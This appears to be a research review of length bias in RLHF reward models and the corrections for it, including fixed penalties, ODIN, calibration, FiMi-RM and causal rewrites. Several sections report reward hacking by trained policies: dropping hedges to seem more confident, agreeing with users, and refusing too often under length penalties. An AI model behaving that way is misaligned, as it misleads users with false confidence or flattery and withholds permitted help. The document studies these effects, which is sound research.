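Many models work through a problem in a reasoning trace before answering. Users may never read the trace, so its length matters mainly because it affects whether the answer is right.

More reasoning helps only up to a point. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared models that had the same training setup but used different methods to control length. In both mathematics and programming, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. However, a model's most frequent answer over repeated attempts kept getting more accurate as the reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts had levelled off or fallen.

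Longer reasoning can make a model's most common answer right more often while making its individual attempts less accurate on average. Suppose a model tries each of two problems ten times. With short reasoning, it gets the first right nine times and the second three times, and most of its wrong attempts at the second give the same answer. It is right in 60% of attempts, but its most common answer is right for only the first problem. With long reasoning, it gets the first right six times and the second four times, and its wrong answers are all different. It is right in only 50% of attempts, but its most common answer is right for both problems.

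*Critical Thinking* (2025) found that the best length differed for each combination of task and model, and that it was longer for models trained to reason than for ordinary chat models. The study relied on natural variation in length instead of assigning it. A long trace may be a sign that the model made a mistake and had to backtrack, so cutting it short wouldn't necessarily make the answer right.

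Unnecessary calculations can also cause errors in the text that users read. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee with arithmetic questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out long calculations and sometimes got them wrong. GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to prefer the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

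A model can reason at length and still answer briefly. YapBench measures excess length in the final answer only. Switching on reasoning barely changed it for GPT-5.2 (87 to 90 characters) or Claude Opus 4.5 (97 to 99), but roughly halved it for DeepSeek V3.2 (426 to 215) and tripled it for Qwen-Plus (267 to 800).

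## Corrections for length and their side effects

A developer who wants a model to stop padding its answers can reduce the extra reward that longer answers receive. Every correction depends on an assumption about how much of that extra reward is undeserved. The simplest assumes all of it is and subtracts the same amount for each token. Others vary the rate with length, compare answers that say the same thing, or allow for the fact that some prompts need longer answers than others.

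### A fixed penalty per token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points, λ, for each token:

r′ = r − λ × tokens

Subtracting λ points per token, as in length-regularized DPO, exactly cancels an undeserved bonus of λ points per token, but few reward models give such a constant bonus. Suppose one gives 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, and the developer picks λ = 0.004 as a compromise. The penalty is then too weak below 100 tokens, where a 100-token answer still scores 0.3 points more than an equally good 50-token answer. It is too strong above 100 tokens, where a 300-token answer scores 0.8 points less than an equally good 100-token answer and has only a 31% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula.

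The length penalty also applies to useful words. A warning about carbon monoxide might take 40 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.08 points at λ = 0.002. If including the warning doesn't raise the reward model's score and β = 0.02, the penalty divides the odds of including it by e⁴, or about 55, at the optimum.

### ODIN's separate score for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, on the same network. Training fits the sum of their scores to the preference pairs, while pushing one score to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The length head can then account for wins that length explains, much as the length term does in style control. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the other score alone.

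ODIN does not require guessing the size of the length bonus. It forces the correlation between the quality score and length to zero, but correlation measures only a straight-line relation, so the score could still rise up to some length and fall beyond it. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, an accurate quality score should correlate with length, and removing that correlation removes some of the quality signal.

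Lamparth and colleagues, who surveyed 30 works on correcting preference training, report that ODIN brought the quality head's correlation with length close to zero on new preference pairs. Policies trained with ODIN also scored higher than ordinary policies at the same answer length.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores afterwards. To correct the score of a 300-token answer, their method takes a large set of scored answers, finds those closest to 300 tokens, and fits a line of score against length in which the nearest answers count most. The height of the line at 300 tokens is the estimated contribution of length, m:

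r′ = r − γ × m(length)

The strength of the correction, γ, is normally 1. At that setting, if answers of about 300 tokens average 1.2 points, a 300-token answer that scores 1.5 has a corrected score of 0.3. Because the method fits a new line at each length, the estimated bias can follow a curve, unlike a fixed penalty. However, the method treats any difference in average score between short and long answers as bias, so it assumes that average quality is the same at every length.

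In the original results, according to Lamparth and colleagues, calibration raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. DPO on calibrated scores had a length-controlled win rate about 7 to 9.5 points higher than DPO on uncorrected scores.

Lamparth and colleagues then tested the method on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When they pooled AlpacaEval answers to all prompts, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On the GSM8K mathematics problems it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

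The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration. The length-controlled win rate compares the answers chosen after calibration with those chosen before it.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
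| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

Calibration worked as intended for the old DeBERTa model, which had a strong length bias. After calibration, the four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K.

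Differences between prompts could produce both errors. Suppose length doesn't affect a reward model's scores within each prompt, but answers to prompts that call for 100 more tokens tend to score 0.2 points higher. Calibration subtracts this increase, so the longer of two answers to the same prompt loses points even though its length hadn't raised its score. In mathematics the pattern may be reversed, because hard problems have longer solutions and lower scores. Calibration would then add points for length. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the signs in the table.

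The damage was small in most cases. All the win rates are within two points of 50%, and only AllenAI-Llama-8B lost much accuracy in mathematics. Lamparth and colleagues also kept γ at 1 for every model, although tuning it might have helped. The correction from Fein and colleagues, which projects out a length direction, usually did better in the same test. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

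### FiMi-RM's alternating training

FiMi-RM, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, also allows the length bias to follow a curve, but removes it while the reward model is still training. The first two stages produce an ordinary reward model, which gives a score r, and a small network, which predicts that score from length alone. The small network is trained to maximize |ρ(r, r̂)|, the absolute value of the correlation between the score and its prediction r̂.

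In the final stage the two models take turns, eight training steps each. The small network keeps updating its curve, and the reward model minimises

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, r̂)|

The first term keeps the scores in line with the labels. The second penalises the reward model for any score that the small network can predict from length. Training the two models in turns matters because the reward model could otherwise avoid the penalty by changing how its scores depend on length, for example by rewarding length only above 100 tokens. The small network would learn the new pattern at its next turn.

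The correlation is computed across a batch of answers to different prompts, so FiMi-RM, like post-hoc calibration, targets the pooled relation between score and length. Zhao and colleagues did not report correlations among answers to the same prompt.

FiMi-RM was compared with a plain reward model, a fixed penalty and ODIN on about 5,000 test pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. The longer answer was the preferred one in 58% of the pairs.

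| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: all pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Gemma2-9B: all pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

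FiMi-RM was less accurate than the plain reward model on pairs where the longer answer had won (by 7 points for Qwen and 12 for Gemma) and more accurate on pairs where the shorter answer had won (by 9 and 19 points). Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy did not reflect real skill, because a model that always picked the longer answer would get every pair in the first group right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which supports their argument.

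Equal accuracy in the two groups is not necessarily the right target. Suppose the longer answer really is better in 63% of pairs, and raters pick the better answer 80% of the time whatever its length. The longer answer then wins 58% of the labels, as it did here. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 87% of the labels in which the longer answer won but 70% of those in which the shorter one won, because a larger share of the labels favoring shorter answers are mistakes. This 17-point gap lies between the plain Qwen model's 24 points and FiMi-RM's 8. We don't know how accurate these raters were, so we can't tell from the table whether FiMi-RM removed the right amount of bias or too much.

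Zhao and colleagues next used the reward models to choose the best of eight answers and to label 8,000 pairs for DPO. Each cell below shows the average answer length in tokens and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against the model before preference training.

| Reward model | Qwen, best of eight | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best of eight | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 148; 68.3% | 254; 58.6% | 179; 62.9% | 267; 57.4% |
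| Fixed penalty | 144; 69.2% | 227; 57.7% | 158; 62.7% | 250; 57.8% |
| ODIN | 115; 71.4% | 244; 58.9% | 168; 63.5% | 214; 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 125; 72.6% | 174; 62.2% | 123; 66.7% | 189; 59.5% |

FiMi-RM had the highest win rate in every column and the shortest answers in three of the four. It also had the highest win rates before any adjustment for length, where the judge's bias toward long answers should have counted against it. Compared with the plain reward model, it shortened Qwen's answers after DPO by 31% and raised the unadjusted win rate from 61.7% to 67.3%, so much of the removed text was not making the answers better, at least for this judge.

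GPT-4 was the only judge behind these win rates, and it never compared the four methods directly with one another. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, and with 805 instructions, chance could account for some of the smaller leads, such as FiMi-RM's 1.2 points over ODIN in the first column. They report the fixed penalty at only one strength, which was evidently mild, since it left the reward model almost as biased as before. A stronger penalty might have done better or worse. The win rates also don't measure whether the shorter answers kept the facts and warnings a reader needs.

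Qwen also scored higher on two other benchmarks after DPO with FiMi-RM than after DPO with the plain reward model. Its average score on MT-Bench, which an AI judge marks, was 4.82 rather than 4.44, and its accuracy on IFEval was 19.0% rather than 17.4%. These differences are also modest and reported without margins of error.

### Pairs that separate content from length

All the corrections so far look for a relation between length and score in ordinary answers, where longer ones often do contain more. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead create answers in which either length or content changes while the other stays the same.

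Suppose a reward model scores answer A above answer B. Both explain how to boil an egg, but A is padded and leaves out cooling the egg under the cold tap, while B is shorter and includes that step. Kim and colleagues use a program to shorten A to B's length by cutting filler and repetition, without changing its meaning. If the reward model then scores B higher, its original ranking probably depended on length. The researchers make several rewrites of both answers and classify the pair as biased if more than half of the new comparisons reverse the original ranking.

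For a biased pair, they add the shortened A against B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also write worse versions of answers at the same length, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information, and label the original as the winner. Length cannot predict the label in either kind of pair. In the earlier example of the key fact, the length bonus disappeared when the longer answer had the fact only half the time. Rewriting can move a dataset towards that condition without discarding real pairs.

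The method doesn't assume that long and short answers are equally good on average, but it does need rewrites that change only what they are supposed to. Kim and colleagues filter the rewrites with a classifier that checks whether they keep the original meaning, but it may miss a lost nuance or caveat. The reward model could then change its ranking for a good reason, and the change would be treated as bias in the training data. No person labels the new pairs. "The same length" is also approximate, because it means falling in the same one of five bands, and the top band may be wide.

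Lamparth and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with these pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained with the uncorrected reward model, and gave shorter answers. They warn that Kim and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy only on pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so a reward model that favoured short answers too strongly would still score well. Kim and colleagues' version of ODIN produced a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the model before preference training, which suggests that something went wrong in that run.

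### When the prompt calls for length

People sometimes ask for a long answer, and some questions need one even when nobody asks. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they ignored this legitimate influence of length. In their view, the correction should depend on the question because the length people want depends on it.

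They keep ODIN's two heads but don't discard the one for length:

r = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

The model learns the weight w from the prompt. The weight should be close to zero for the egg question and larger for a request to explain a tax return.

Bu and colleagues tested two uniform corrections, ODIN and balancing the preference pairs by length, on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. Both corrections more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on those prompts. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because a model that always picked the longer answer would never fail on them. But both corrections also lowered accuracy across all pairs; balancing reduced it by 3.2 points. FiMi-RM's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it was measured on different data.

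Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on WebGPT's questions, starting from a model whose answers averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o compared each corrected policy with the uncorrected one, and each comparison was a win, a loss or a tie.

| Correction | Average tokens | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 261 | | |
| Balanced pairs | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Weight that depends on the prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

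Balancing the pairs made answers much shorter than before preference training, and the AI judge's ratings were clearly unfavorable. ODIN removed most of the growth in length, and its ratings were about even. The adaptive weight removed about half of the growth and was the only correction with favorable ratings. This supports the idea that some of the growth was useful, although an AI judge with a length bias would also tend to rank the policies in this order. Each result comes from a single run, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that comparing policies after the same number of training steps, instead of at the same length, may be unfair to ODIN.

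The adaptive weight is learned from the same labels as the rest of the reward model. If raters favour long answers to medical questions because they look thorough, the model will learn that medical questions need long answers. The correction can identify prompts where raters reward length, but not whether they have good reason to.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can reduce length bias and still do harm, because the policy then learns to raise its score in other ways. A reward model usually favours several features that only loosely indicate quality, such as length, a confident tone and agreement with the user, and removing one leaves the others in place.

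To demonstrate this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and a fixed penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100

They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each run with four random seeds. Afterwards, they asked each model 1,000 open trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows 95% intervals in brackets.

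| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
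| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The last row shows the chance that stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

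The stronger penalty shortened answers, but it also made the model slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so preference training alone did not cause the changes. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed steady throughout, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

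Lamparth and colleagues think hedging is the link. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, and earlier experiments found that reward models score the same answer higher when its stated confidence is higher. A policy that drops its hedges therefore avoids some of the length penalty and earns a higher score from the reward model.

The figures only partly support this account. Between no penalty and a penalty of 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but higher confidence accounted for just 4 of those 19 points. The rest came from lower accuracy, and a more confident tone doesn't by itself explain why a model would get more trivia questions wrong. The penalty may also have removed hedges simply because they add length, not because the reward model prefers confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether that preference had more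 influence on the penalised policies. To test this, they suggest regressing the scores on stated confidence, within prompts and at equal length.

There was also little excess length to correct. The training setup capped answers at 256 tokens, and without a penalty they grew only from 192 tokens to 204. A penalty of 4 returned them to roughly their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy at that setting were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The clear harm came with a penalty that made answers much shorter than they were originally. The experiment is therefore better evidence against an excessive penalty than against penalties in general.

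The experiment is also small, with one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and 600 training steps. Accuracy at the highest penalty has a wide interval, from 29% to 52%, so that drop is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked all the trivia answers, so an error in its marking would affect accuracy and both confidence measures together. Lamparth and colleagues also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy without adding any false statements. Results might differ for larger models, or for longer training without such a tight cap.

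Other results suggest the problem isn't confined to this setup. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Miao and colleagues that used the same type of penalty with PPO on three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse too often. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

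A length penalty could also make a model more likely to agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post, apparently because telling people they were right takes fewer words than explaining why they weren't. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was 65% before training, and 58%, 65% and 60% after training with the three penalties.

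### Why a fixed test set can miss the harm

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as the one in RewardBench. This shows how the model ranks existing answers, but a policy in training writes new ones, and the effect of the correction depends on what correlates with length in those new answers.

The earlier formula for the shift in mean length, covariance divided by β, makes this concrete. Suppose a reward model adds up three features, length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy matters to the reader. The correction removes length and leaves the rest. If the features follow bell curves, the correction changes the trained policy by

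change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in accuracy = −cov(length, accuracy) / β

where cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, rewarding length had been raising accuracy as a by-product, and removing the reward gives that up. If longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length had been holding confidence down.

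Lamparth and colleagues use this setting to prove that no test on fixed answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof applies one reward model and one correction to four starting models. The table follows this proof with β = 1, but reverses the sign of the link between length and confidence so that confidence rises, as in the GRPO experiment.

| In the starting model, longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
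|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate (−0.5) | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| Less accurate (−0.5), less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 | It helps, with a side effect |
| More accurate (+0.25), less confident (−0.5) | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| More accurate (+0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, their scores and their true accuracy are the same in all four rows, so every statistic calculated from them is too. Adding more test answers, or a separate set for confidence, doesn't help unless the answers come from the policies themselves.

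One exception is a test set of answers written by the starting model. If the developer knows β, they can estimate what the trained policy will write by reweighting those answers by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model almost never produces, and the worst unexpected behaviour is likely to be among those answers.

A fixed test can also miss a change in scale. A correction that halves every difference between scores acts like doubling β, but it doesn't change accuracy on the test. The policy may then look more restrained because training has moved it less, even if the correction didn't reduce the length bias.

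The proof concerns what a test can guarantee, and fixed tests may still be informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the models' performance in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with their performance in PPO. A developer choosing between a good and a bad reward model would learn a lot from such a test, but would learn little about how training will be affected by a correction that, like FiMi-RM, changes overall accuracy by less than a point.

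### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues propose running the reward model with and without the correction, either in best-of-n selection or in a short training run, and comparing the resulting answers. The comparison should cover quality and features the correction didn't target, including at least confidence and agreement with the user. Developers should repeat it with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. They should also report how much the spread of the scores changed.

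If quality falls, they recommend trying the correction at partial strength. If removing all of the estimated length bonus makes answers worse but removing half makes them better than before, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes answers worse, length probably gave the reward model information it couldn't get elsewhere.

None of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to pass this standard. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though two of those failures appeared only in tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves. One of the other three is length-regularized DPO, whose win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Park and colleagues had attributed the drop to chance, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was too large for that. Another twelve works reported better policies but didn't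 measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. These missing measurements don't show that the corrections caused harm, and several of them may well be sound.

The proposed standard is also strict in counting any change in an untargeted feature as a side effect, even a fall in confidence that readers might welcome. It can only cover the features that somebody chose to measure. An independent audit of the reward model from the GRPO experiment found that it gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with an invented quotation from a named official. A check of length, confidence and agreement would not catch either preference. The measure of quality needs to be chosen as carefully as the features, since in the GRPO experiment accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points while MMLU scores did not fall.
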